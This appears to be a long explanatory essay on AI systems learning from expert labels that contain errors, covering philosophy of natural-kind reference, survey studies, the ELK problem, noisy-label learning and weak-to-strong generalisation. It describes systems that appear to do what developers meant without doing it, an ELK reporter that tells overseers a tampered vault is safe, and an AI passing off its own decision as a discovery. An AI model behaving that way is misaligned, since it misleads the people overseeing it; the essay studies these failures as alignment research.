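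Programmers can't solve the problem by telling the system to trust them completely, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same. If the system reads enough about human nature to think there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overrate everything they say, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8% sure of anything. If they claim to be 99% sure of 100 statements and only 95 are true, the system will probably treat their "99%" as 95% from then on. Yudkowsky expects the system to cope with honest mistakes, because a mistake on one subject needn't imply a mistake on another. A deliberate lie about something basic is much worse, since it casts doubt on nearly everything else the programmers told it. Even perfectly honest experts lose influence as the system learns, which formal models of deference also predict.

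The hospital can sometimes check for itself, because untreated diseases tend to get worse. Suppose this one visibly progresses within two years in 30% of untreated patients. System B, which tracks the disease, flags 10 patients whom the panel cleared. If B is right, the chance that none of the 10 gets worse in that time is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. System C, which repeats the panel's errors and adds its own, also flags 10 such patients, but they are healthy and none will develop symptoms. Waiting two years would usually distinguish B from C, but it would leave 10 people untreated who may be ill.

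A similar check may not exist for broader goals. Yudkowsky acknowledges that external reference semantics doesn't explain where the programmers' knowledge of Friendliness comes from. A disease leaves traces in the body that anyone can look for later, but it is much harder to identify evidence that a system was right about the good of humanity when everyone else was wrong.

### Knowing what people meant

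A system that knows more about medicine than the pathologists may also know better than they do what they meant by "the disease". The problem may then seem to solve itself, on the grounds that any system clever enough to be dangerous will also understand its instructions.

But a system can know what people want without aiming for it, just as a swindler can know exactly what his victim wants without wanting it for him. The system's objective determines what it does with that knowledge. If the version of system A that aims only to match the panel learned everything about the disease and about the pathologists' hopes, it would use this knowledge to predict their mistakes more accurately. It might even predict that the pathologists would be horrified to find out, and still copy their mistakes.

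Telling the system to "do what we mean" doesn't remove the difficulty, because developers still have to give it the objective of following that instruction. They have to shape that objective while they are building the system, so they can't leave the job to the finished system's superior understanding. In practice, they reward behaviour that looks to them like doing what they meant, and a system can learn to appear to do what they meant without doing it.

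The order in which systems learn has become more favourable, though. Early discussions often imagined a system that received its goal first and learned about people later. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing before training them to follow instructions, so a model already has something close to the pathologists' concept of the disease when the second stage begins. The developers may only need to connect the objective to that concept, which should be easier than having to build the concept too. But the model also has the concept of what pathologists *call* the disease, and the training has to connect the objective to the right one.

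### When the categories don't match

The connection can also break later if the system's picture of the world changes. Suppose a system's goal is to make diamonds, which its programmers defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. It then adopts a better theory of physics that mentions only protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal now refers to something its theory doesn't contain. This goal is easy to translate, because a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. People who talked about gold before modern chemistry were similarly lucky, since most of what they called gold turned out to be a single element.

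Diseases may be harder to translate. Suppose the system describes a patient's tissue by the activity of 20,000 genes, and no pattern in this description matches what the pathologists call diseased. It could estimate, for each state $n$ of the tissue, the probability $p(n)$ that the old category "healthy" applies. If a healthy patient was worth 1 under the old goal and a diseased patient 0, the new goal would be

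$$U(n) = p(n)\cdot 1 + (1 - p(n))\cdot 0 = p(n).$$

This works for tissue like the samples that pathologists have already judged. For tissue unlike anything they have seen, the system has no basis for an estimate and might default to 0.5. It could then raise an incurable patient's score from 0 to 0.5 by altering his tissue until it fitted neither category. If unfamiliar states scored 0 instead, the system would have no reason to do this. But it would also reject a new treatment that made patients perfectly well and left their tissue unlike anything in the textbooks.

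Testing the translation on known samples may not reveal the problem. If two translations disagree about one state in 10,000, then 1,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of including no state where they differ. But a system that searches for high-scoring states may quickly find a state where they do.

A system that treats its goal as a hypothesis is better off here than one with a fixed description. It can give up the old description, look for whatever that description was approximating, and ask the pathologists when it is unsure. But they can answer only questions they understand. They can look at tissue under a microscope and say whether it seems diseased. If the system shows them a pattern in the activity of 20,000 genes and asks whether this is what they had in mind, they will probably have to rely on the system's own judgment.

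## When experts can be wrong about what falls under a concept

In the panel example, every case of the disease has the same underlying cause, so the pathologists can be wrong about a sample even when they all agree. Other concepts that people leave to experts work differently. When astronomers voted in 2006 on what counts as a planet, no observation could have shown that the vote was wrong. If only the experts' opinion makes a verdict right, a system that knows more than they do has nothing to correct, and there is no underlying kind for it to find. It is often hard to tell which side of the Euthyphro contrast a concept falls on, and many concepts fall partly on both.

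### Gold and jade

Gold is the easy case, since chemists discovered that it is the element with 79 protons in each nucleus. Suppose a dealer tells a system to buy gold, and the system can detect an alloy that the assayers mistake for gold. The system buys the alloy if its target is the expert verdict, but refuses if its target is the underlying kind. It also refuses if its target is the corrected verdict, as long as the corrections include a test that the assayers would trust.

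For thousands of years, the jade that Chinese carvers used was a tough stone mineralogists now call nephrite. In the eighteenth century large amounts of a similar stone, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma, and in 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the two are different minerals. If "jade" worked like "gold", jadeite would not count as jade, but today both stones do. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Metapsychology's review of Joseph LaPorte's book of that title, says that the Chinese were unsure for a while and then extended the word to the new stone. They could also have refused, and neither choice would have been a mistake.

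Stones of the same mineral don't always share a name. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, and when they found blue stones of the same mineral, they called those topaz too. But rubies and sapphires are both corundum, and nobody calls blue corundum a ruby.

Suppose a merchant in 1780 tells a system to buy only jade, just as the first jadeite reaches his town. A system that aims at the expert verdict gets no clear answer, because the carvers disagree. Explaining the chemistry to them doesn't help, since they could understand what the new stone is and still either accept or reject it. A system that aims at the underlying kind has to choose between nephrite alone and some broader category of tough, carvable stone. The system should ask the merchant, but his answer will be a decision about what to count as jade, rather than evidence about what jade was all along. The answers of Yudkowsky's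 programmers, by contrast, are evidence about the system's real goal.

LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that scientists often make such decisions when they seem to be making discoveries. LaPorte thinks that the older word "fish" was vague, and that scientists made "whales are not fish" true by refining it. On the usual view, they discovered that whales are mammals and not fish, and everyone who had called whales fish was wrong. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law about fish oil covered whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury found that the law covered whale oil. If LaPorte is right, the jurors may not have been mistaken about whales.

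Scientists don't seem to follow a fixed rule when they refine a word's meaning. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, for example, treats the question of whether birds will count as dinosaurs as a matter for decision. So an AI that knew all the science still couldn't work out from it how the experts would decide. It might also settle an open question itself and report its decision as a discovery ("jadeite isn't really jade"), and people who knew less would find it hard to tell that it had done so.

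LaPorte's view still allows discovery, rather than decision, to settle some questions about what falls under a concept, since what counted as gold wasn't open in the way that what counted as jade was. Defenders of the usual view don't have to claim that every kind has a hidden microscopic essence, and Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, disputes the charge that they do.

Just as people use the word "jade" for two different minerals, doctors use "diabetes" for two diseases with different causes, because both raise blood sugar. An AI told to "treat diabetes" doesn't have to find out whether diabetes is really one disease or two, as long as it gives each patient the right drug.

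### Planets, depression and death

Astronomers had no agreed definition of "planet" in 2005, when they found Eris, a distant body that then seemed larger than Pluto. Either Eris was the tenth planet or Pluto was not a planet. The International Astronomical Union first considered counting almost any body that orbits the Sun and is massive enough to be round, which would have given twelve planets. In August 2006 its members voted for a stricter definition, which also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of other bodies and leaves only eight planets.

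Better telescopes raised the question, but a vote answered it. The result wasn't arbitrary, because each of the eight is thousands of times as massive as everything else near its orbit put together, while Pluto is only a small part of the material near its own. But being round is a real physical difference too. A system with the expert verdict as its target would list nine planets the day before the vote and eight the day after, which seems right. The corrected verdict adds nothing, since the astronomers already knew the relevant facts and still disagreed. A system looking for the underlying kind would have found at least two, and it would have had no grounds for telling the astronomers that they had picked the wrong one. (Some philosophers think that later usage can settle what a word meant earlier. If so, the vote also decided what "planet" had meant in 1930.)

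The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines major depression by a checklist of nine symptoms. A patient needs at least five during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Patients can meet this condition in 227 ways, and two who meet it may share only one symptom. The manual used to make an exception for most people who had lost someone in the previous two months. The association removed the exception in 2013, and after that some grieving people had major depression who wouldn't have had it under the old criteria. Psychiatrists had evidence for the change, because depression after a death looks much like depression after other losses. But the same evidence could have supported extending the exception to other losses, so the association had to decide which to do.

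Suppose a system finds that these 227 symptom combinations come from four separate brain disorders and, in some patients, from ordinary grief. If it aims at the expert verdict, it treats everyone who meets the checklist, including the grieving. If it aims at the corrected verdict, its treatment depends on whether psychiatrists would respond to the finding by splitting the diagnosis or keeping one name, as doctors did with diabetes. If it aims at the underlying kind, it can treat each of the four disorders. But it can't determine from brain scans alone whether grief is a disorder, because that depends partly on which kinds of suffering people think medicine should treat.

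Ventilators separated signs of death that had always occurred together. Before them, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped too. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting patients as dead if their brains had permanently stopped working, even if a machine kept them breathing. Most American states now accept either this criterion or the older one based on heartbeat and breathing. In 2013, doctors in California declared a girl named Jahi McMath dead on the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that criterion, and she was legally alive there until 2018, though no test could have shown which state was right.

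Doctors can be wrong about whether a brain has stopped working. The usual American legal definition of brain death requires the loss of *all* brain functions, but in some patients who meet the standard tests, a small part of the brain still controls hormones. Suppose a system instructed to "take organs only from the dead" detects this in a patient whom doctors have declared dead. Telling the doctors may not change their verdict, because many neurologists already know about the hormones and don't think they matter once consciousness has gone for good. The underlying kind that "death" refers to could also be either the end of consciousness or the end of the body's control over itself. The system has discovered something important about the patient, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide which of these counts as death.

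### One sample, many kinds

The causal theory of reference explains how people can talk about gold without being able to define it. Someone names a sample, other people pick up the word, and the word then refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the sample. But a gold nugget is also a metal, a chemical element and a heavy yellow object, and naming it doesn't settle which of these kinds the word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as", because the speaker somehow has to name the nugget *as* gold and not *as* metal.

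The panel's samples leave a similar choice open. Suppose the 100 diseased samples share ten features that none of the healthy ones has, such as a certain bacterium, a certain strain of it and a certain pattern of scarring. Any combination of these features then fits all 1,000 samples, and there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1023$ combinations. The choice between them matters only for a patient who has some of the features but not others, for example the same bacterium in a new strain.

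One reply is that people name samples with a rough description in mind, so someone who says "this disease" isn't naming a scar. Another is that a word refers to the feature that explains most of the others, so if the bacterium causes the scarring, the bacterium is the better candidate. These replies rule out most of the 1,023 selections, but they don't settle whether the new strain is the same disease. Sometimes no single feature explains the rest, and the word may not refer to any underlying kind.

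### Mass before relativity

Words can be open in this way even in an exact science, as the philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973. Physicists after Newton believed that mass multiplied by velocity gives momentum, and also that an object's mass is the same for every observer. According to the theory of relativity, nothing has both properties. An object has a proper mass $m$, which is the same for every observer, and a relativistic mass, which depends on its speed $v$ and the speed of light $c$:

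$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Momentum is velocity times *relativistic* mass. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. At the speed at which the Earth travels around the Sun, proper and relativistic mass differ by about five parts in a billion, so nobody before Einstein had any reason to say which one they meant by "mass".

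On Field's view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, there was no fact about whether physicists before Einstein meant rest mass or relativistic mass, and "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true. "Mass is the same for every observer" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are each true on only one reading, so they are neither true nor false. But anyone who asserted both together said something false, because neither reading makes both true.

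A system that treats its goal as a hypothesis might give each reading of "mass" a probability of 50% and look for evidence about which one people meant. If Field is right, no evidence should change those probabilities, because there is no fact about which one they meant. The system would do better to act only where both readings lead to the same action, and to ask for a decision elsewhere. In the hospital, it would treat the patients who are ill on every reasonable reading of "the disease", which may be nearly all of them, and ask about the others.

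### Categories that attract words

Some philosophers think that far fewer words are open than these examples suggest. According to a view called reference magnetism, some categories are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real divisions in the world. Väyrynen (2018), in *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory*, explains how this would settle a word's meaning when several precise meanings fit people's use of it equally well. If one meaning is more natural or more fundamental than the others, the word has that meaning, even though nobody chose it.

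Reference magnetism can explain why "green" doesn't mean "grue". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before it. Everything people have correctly called green so far is also grue. Similarly, the panel's record fits a category that switches from diseased tissue to healthy tissue in 2030, but nobody thinks the pathologists mean that category.

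Magnetism also gives a plausible answer about mass. Proper mass is arguably more fundamental, since it doesn't depend on who is measuring, and it is what physicists today usually mean by "mass". But the view does badly with jade. Nephrite is a much more natural category than "nephrite or jadeite", and for thousands of years it was the only stone the carvers called jade, yet the word came to cover both. Naturalness may settle what a word refers to when usage fits two categories equally well, but people can still decide to use the word for the less natural one.

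Someone also has to judge which categories are natural, and a system that knows more than the experts may be much better at it. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks there could be languages with simple words for categories like grue, including some that people would struggle to understand. If a system told the pathologists that a category they struggled to understand was the most natural one close to their use of "disease", they couldn't judge the claim by examining the category, but they could check whether it predicted which patients got worse.

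### Cruelty and Moral Twin Earth

Until the 1980s many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they believed newborns hardly felt pain. Research then showed that the babies' bodies reacted strongly to surgery and that they did better with proper pain relief. Suppose a system in 1980 already knew this and had been told "never be cruel to a patient". It would have gone along with the surgeons if its target was their actual verdict, but it would have insisted on anaesthesia if its target was either their corrected verdict or cruelty itself. The surgeons' verdict changed because they discovered a fact about pain. They presumably already thought it would be cruel to cut into a baby who could feel it when they could prevent the pain.

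People can also agree on all such facts and still disagree about what is cruel. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons examined this kind of disagreement in the early 1990s by adapting a thought experiment from Putnam. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Most philosophers think the inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ, so a visitor from Earth who says "this isn't water" doesn't contradict inhabitants who call it "water".

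On Moral Twin Earth, people's use of moral words has different causes than it does on Earth. Horgan and Timmons wrote about general words such as "good", but the idea applies to "cruel" too. Suppose people on Earth ultimately call acts cruel because they cause more suffering than they prevent, while people on Moral Twin Earth do so because the acts break certain duties to the victim. A surgeon makes one patient suffer against his will in order to learn how to spare a hundred others. A visitor from Earth says this isn't cruel, and the inhabitants say it is. If "cruel" worked like "water", both sides would be right and wouldn't disagree. But they do seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the causes of people's moral talk don't determine what it refers to.

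If so, a system can't find out what cruelty is by working out what makes experts use the word. It would get different answers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth, and it couldn't tell from either answer who was right about the surgeon.

One reply is that the two sides may mean different things by "cruel" and are disagreeing about what to do, or about what the word ought to mean. That would explain the argument, but it wouldn't give the system an underlying kind to identify. Another reply is that both sides could mean the same thing because of reference magnetism. If one moral property is more natural than its rivals, both words refer to it, and one planet is wrong. Väyrynen objects that a property could be fundamental without mattering to what anyone should do. The visitor could accept that the inhabitants' category is the more natural one and still ask why that is a reason to stop the surgeon.

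Richard Boyd defends a causal theory of moral words, and adds that "good" refers to moral goodness only if using the word helps people learn more about moral goodness. Väyrynen thinks this condition answers the charge that causal theories make the reference of moral words accidental. But it also means that nobody can tell which property a moral word refers to without first taking a view on what is good. Designers who hoped to let the system work out what is good would have to answer part of that question themselves or trust the system's answer.

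### Biologists, shoppers and salmon

Philosophers mostly rely on their own sense of how words like "water" work, but other people may use them differently. Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, tested whether ordinary speakers let experts settle what a word applies to. Psychology students read about buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and then learning from the packaging that it was genetically modified, though it looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. In a study with 68 students, 96% of answers still counted a modified food as the real thing, but only about half did when half or nearly all of its genes came from other species. In two further studies, 90 students also read what most biologists said about the food, and 62 read what most shoppers said. The table shows how many answers counted the food as the real thing.

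| Modification | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 87.5% | 24.4% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Half the genes from the same group (for salmon, other fish) | 85.8% | 23.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| Half the genes from outside the group | 62.9% | 27.3% | 44.3% | 31.2% |

The biologists' opinion shifted the students' answers by up to 63 percentage points, and the shoppers' opinion by at most 26. This suggests that the students respected expertise, but when the biologists said no, about a quarter of the answers still went against them. Shoppers have no special knowledge of genes, so their opinion shouldn't have mattered if the students cared only about hidden structure. One student wrote that an apple is defined by how it looks and tastes to non-experts.

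It is also unclear what the students who followed the biologists were deferring to. *Metalinguistic Disagreement and Semantic Externalism* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2022) distinguishes deferring to experts' definition of a word from deferring to a thing's true nature, which experts are only the people most likely to know. Braisby's results fit both. Another question to the students might have separated the two: if the biologists later changed their minds, had the fish been a salmon before that?

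In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people online a story about water, gold or tigers and analysed the answers of the 391 who had understood it. When the liquid looked like water but had a different chemical structure, only 25% said simply that it wasn't water, while 54% preferred a statement that it was water in one sense but ultimately not in another. This kind of answer was also the most popular for gold (68%) and tigers (42%). In another experiment, 193 graduate students, nearly all from elite universities, judged whether fast-growing modified salmon were salmon. They were more inclined to say yes if the fish were for sale at a farmers' market than if a laboratory needed them for tests. An instruction to buy salmon may therefore cover different fish when a cook gives it than when a geneticist does.

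Jussi Haukioja and colleagues have found evidence on both sides. The three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) suggest that people consider both appearance and inner nature, and that they are more willing to use the same word for a new sample the more it resembles familiar ones. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), which put three types of questions to 600 participants, found no support for two separate meanings. Its results fit the view that only inner nature counts. Some of the conflict may come from the wording, since people easily agree that there is "a sense in which" almost anything is true.

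Experts don't use a word like "water" in a single way either. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople. Both groups were equally willing to accept everyday examples of water as types of water, but the chemists were more likely to accept that the same examples were "only partly water". A system that defers to chemists therefore still has to know whether they are using the word in its scientific or everyday sense.

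### What surveys can show about meaning

Some participants in such studies contradict themselves. In experiments by Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), a significant number gave the same answer to the claims that Tibby is a cat although she isn't a mammal and that she isn't a cat but a robot controlled from Mars. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, think such contradictions show a fault in the tests, which use unfamiliar words or fantastic stories. They also object to asking people what a word refers to, because speaking a language doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how reference works.

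Devitt and Porter preferred to look at how people use a word. They told participants about the catoblepas, a bull-like beast with scales and poisonous breath. In the story, medieval biologists had described it after seeing wildebeest and misunderstanding them. Participants then produced their own statements using the word. Devitt and Porter hoped to vindicate the causal theory, on which "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest, but they found that the false description also mattered. They now think that no single theory fits all words for natural kinds, as one would also expect from comparing gold with jade.

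*Semantics, Cross-Category Style* raises a deeper doubt. Toorman and Haukioja took the standard surveys about proper names and replaced the names with words that they had independent reasons to think don't work as the causal theory says. Many participants still gave the answers that researchers usually count as support for the causal theory. Surveys about kinds may have similar problems.

Surveys can show how people sort things, which matters if usage helps give words their meaning. If people never changed their verdicts after learning about hidden structure, it would be hard to explain why a word referred to that structure. But a majority vote can't settle whether a particular ring is gold, and students' views on salmon are weak evidence about what pathologists mean by "disease". How doctors treat their own records is better evidence. Pathologists correct an old diagnosis after an autopsy,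 but doctors don't revise old charts when the threshold for hypertension changes.

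## What systems learn from expert labels that contain errors

A hospital may want its system to detect the disease itself, but most of the training data will be expert verdicts. Suppose it trains the system on the panel's 1,000 judgments, 55 of which are wrong. Training would penalize a system that always identified the disease correctly for those 55 disagreements, but would not penalize one that copied the panel. The hospital can therefore end up training its system to predict the panel's verdicts instead of the disease.

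### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its best-known form. It describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera would show after any given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

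Some of these actions put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. The predictor could forecast that video only by computing that the camera would stop showing the real room, so the predictor contains that information. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting that information.

The natural approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest about cases they can't judge. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions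 and the predicted video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

More labels of the same sort don't help. Both reporters predict every correct label, so a correct label can't favour either of them. A wrong label favours the simulator, because it also predicts people's mistakes. If the hospital had the same panel judge 10,000 samples instead of 1,000, it would collect about 550 errors, ten times as much evidence for the wrong reporter. Very careful labelling could remove the errors, but both reporters would then fit the labels equally well, and the result would depend on which one training happened to produce.

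Training might well find the translator, since a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to locate the predictor's information about diamonds. But translation gets harder as the predictor's model of the world grows larger and stranger, while human reasoning gets no more complicated. A predictor trained on human behaviour also contains a model of human reasoning that a simulator could reuse. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that there are many other possible reporters, which could do their own reasoning in ways that fit all the training answers.

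A system trained on labels from better-informed people can still learn to copy those people, including their mistakes. Suppose someone breaks into the vault's camera system through one of a hundred software flaws, and then labels the video herself. An ordinary observer might not think of that flaw, so a simulator of ordinary observers gets the label wrong. But a simulator of a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right. If AI assistants taught the labellers more, training could produce a simulator of those better-taught people, which would fail as soon as the AI used a trick that even they didn't understand. Likewise, if the hospital retrains its system on the panel's verdicts with the new stain, the system may learn to copy those verdicts and still miss 7 diseased patients.

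Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways to favour the translator without relying on its answers. One remedy uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor has to establish that a thief takes the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show afterwards. A translator can answer after the first step, while a simulator needs the predicted video. So developers could penalise a reporter for relying on results from late in the computation.

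In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Just after the tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. It answers earlier than an honest reporter could, so it receives a smaller penalty, but its answer is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

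The center then held a contest, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one idea based on a series of burglaries in which a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. At the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The diamond's fate is the same as at the ninth attempt, but the simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps. However, if the predictor stores what it knows about the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but completely changes what that state represents, so an honest reporter's answer would jump too.

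Counterexamples like these show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor is built, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan if even one reported tampering. A hospital could do something similar by training several systems and ordering further tests whenever one disagrees with the panel. This helps only if at least one system has learned something other than how to copy the panel.

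### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Some AI systems have long been more accurate than the labels they were trained on. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. With correct training labels, it misread 1.01% of new digits. When they changed half the labels to random wrong digits, it misread 2.29%, and when 80% of the labels were wrong, it misread 8.23%.

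If 80% of the labels on images of a 3 are wrong and the errors spread evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels and "3" still gets 20%. The network learns the most common label for images of that kind, which is the correct one. The correct label loses its lead at an error rate of 90%, when all ten digits are equally common.

For yes-or-no labels, let $e(x)$ be the share of wrong labels among cases that look like $x$ to the learner. A learner that picks the most common label is right about $x$ if $e(x) < 1/2$ and wrong if $e(x) > 1/2$, whatever the overall error rate. Suppose, as in the panel example, that pathologists miss a tenth of diseased samples. If they miss a tenth of every kind, through tiredness or distraction, a learner with enough data can find all the diseased samples. If they always miss one recognisable form of the disease, the learner will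 always miss it too, and its predictions will match the labels perfectly.

Guan and colleagues then studied real doctors, who grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The doctors agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time. Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict the grade each of 31 doctors would give, and then learned how much weight to give each prediction. For comparison, they trained another network in the usual way, on the average opinion for each image. They tested the networks against the grades of three retina specialists, who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. The network trained on average opinions was wrong on 23.83% of the test images, and the one that modelled and weighted each doctor separately made fewer errors.

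In effect, Guan and colleagues built 31 human simulators and combined them into a better judge. So a system can learn to predict experts without repeating their mistakes, as long as different experts make different ones. Weighting the doctors differently can't remove a mistake that all 31 make. The test may not reveal it either, since the three specialists had the same kind of training.

Many errors repeat. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and each one that was reviewed went to five paid online workers. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and most of the errors were systematic. The ImageNet validation set had 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000.

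On the images with wrong labels, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They had become better at predicting the labelling process, including its errors. The overall rankings of the networks didn't change when Northcutt and colleagues corrected the test sets. But if mislabelled examples had been 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, a small network would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels.

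### Weak teachers and strong students

If larger models always copied their teachers' faults more closely, people would have little hope of supervising systems that know more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. They couldn't yet study people supervising a superhuman system, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two the large model had closed:

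$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's performance when trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did no harm. If the panel is the teacher and perfect accuracy is the ceiling, system A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores −1.

Burns and colleagues called the effect weak-to-strong generalisation. On language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered roughly a quarter of the gap. When they also rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80%. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the student typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Larger students also copied fewer of their teacher's errors, the opposite of what Northcutt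 and colleagues had found. The large language models had probably already learned the right concept in their earlier training, so the labels only had to show which concept to use.

A theorem that Moses Charikar and colleagues published in 2024 shows when to expect such gains. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_w$ the weak teacher's labels, and $f_s$ the function closest to those labels among all the functions that the student can learn. If the truth is one of these functions, and any weighted average of two of them is also among them, then

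$$\lVert f_s - f^* \rVert^2 \le \lVert f_w - f^* \rVert^2 - \lVert f_s - f_w \rVert^2.$$

The student's squared error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between student and teacher. The student improves on the teacher because it can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. If it can, its best fit matches the labels exactly, and the guaranteed gain is zero.

Burns and colleagues worried that a future system trained on an enormous amount of human writing may reproduce human errors more easily than their large models reproduced the errors of small ones. Their large models had also been trained on many examples of people doing the same tasks well, and such examples may not exist for tasks that nobody can do.

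Later work has tried to train models without human labels. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen, who had led the experiments on misled evaluators, and other researchers had a language model label a set of questions by itself. Their method searched for labels that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones, and better than training on labels from paid workers. But the method failed on an arbitrary concept, a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that concept stand out to the model. "Diseased" and "what a pathologist would call diseased" probably both stand out, and labels for either can be perfectly consistent, so the method might find either one.

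A hospital could also use AI systems as teachers, hoping that their errors would differ from the student's. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that students gain more from a teacher whose knowledge differs from their own. But they also found that different language models make more similar mistakes as they improve, so such teachers may be getting harder to find.

### Training on patients' pain

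When experts share a blind spot, developers can train on something other than the experts' opinion. A team of American researchers did this in 2021 for knee arthritis. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists see the same amount of damage on their X-rays. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage that radiologists don't grade, because doctors developed the standard five-step scale decades ago in white British populations.

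The researchers had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients, with X-rays, radiologists' grades and the patients' own pain scores. They trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray and tested it on 1,295 patients held out of training. Among these patients, the average gap in pain between Black patients and the others was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of each gap the two measures of damage account for.

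| Gap in pain by | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

The network still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and it did so better than the radiologists' grade within each group. This suggests it was not just detecting race or poverty from the X-ray and predicting more pain on that basis. It also identified patients who would be in severe pain at later visits, even among those who started with the same pain. When trained without any Black patients, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it averaged 4.9 times as much.

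The difference could affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to get a new knee. If surgeons required severe pain and severe damage, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the radiologists' grade and 22% under the network's. The researchers couldn't test whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

A network trained only on the grades could hardly have found the missing damage. If a feature of the knee has no effect on the grade, no number of grades will reveal that it hurts. The radiologists leave it out on every X-ray, so their error repeats. Pain scores contain a great deal of error too, but much of it comes from things like a bad night or a stressful month, which have little to do with what the X-ray shows and so tend to cancel out. (The researchers didn't ignore the experts. They also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grades,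 to steer it towards medically meaningful features.)

But pain is an imperfect measure of the disease. Many people with badly damaged knees feel little or no pain, and many with healthy-looking knees feel a lot. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. A system that chose treatments to lower pain scores could do very well by prescribing opioids, which leave the joint unchanged. Training on an outcome such as pain therefore replaces the experts' judgment with another proxy for the disease, which has different errors.

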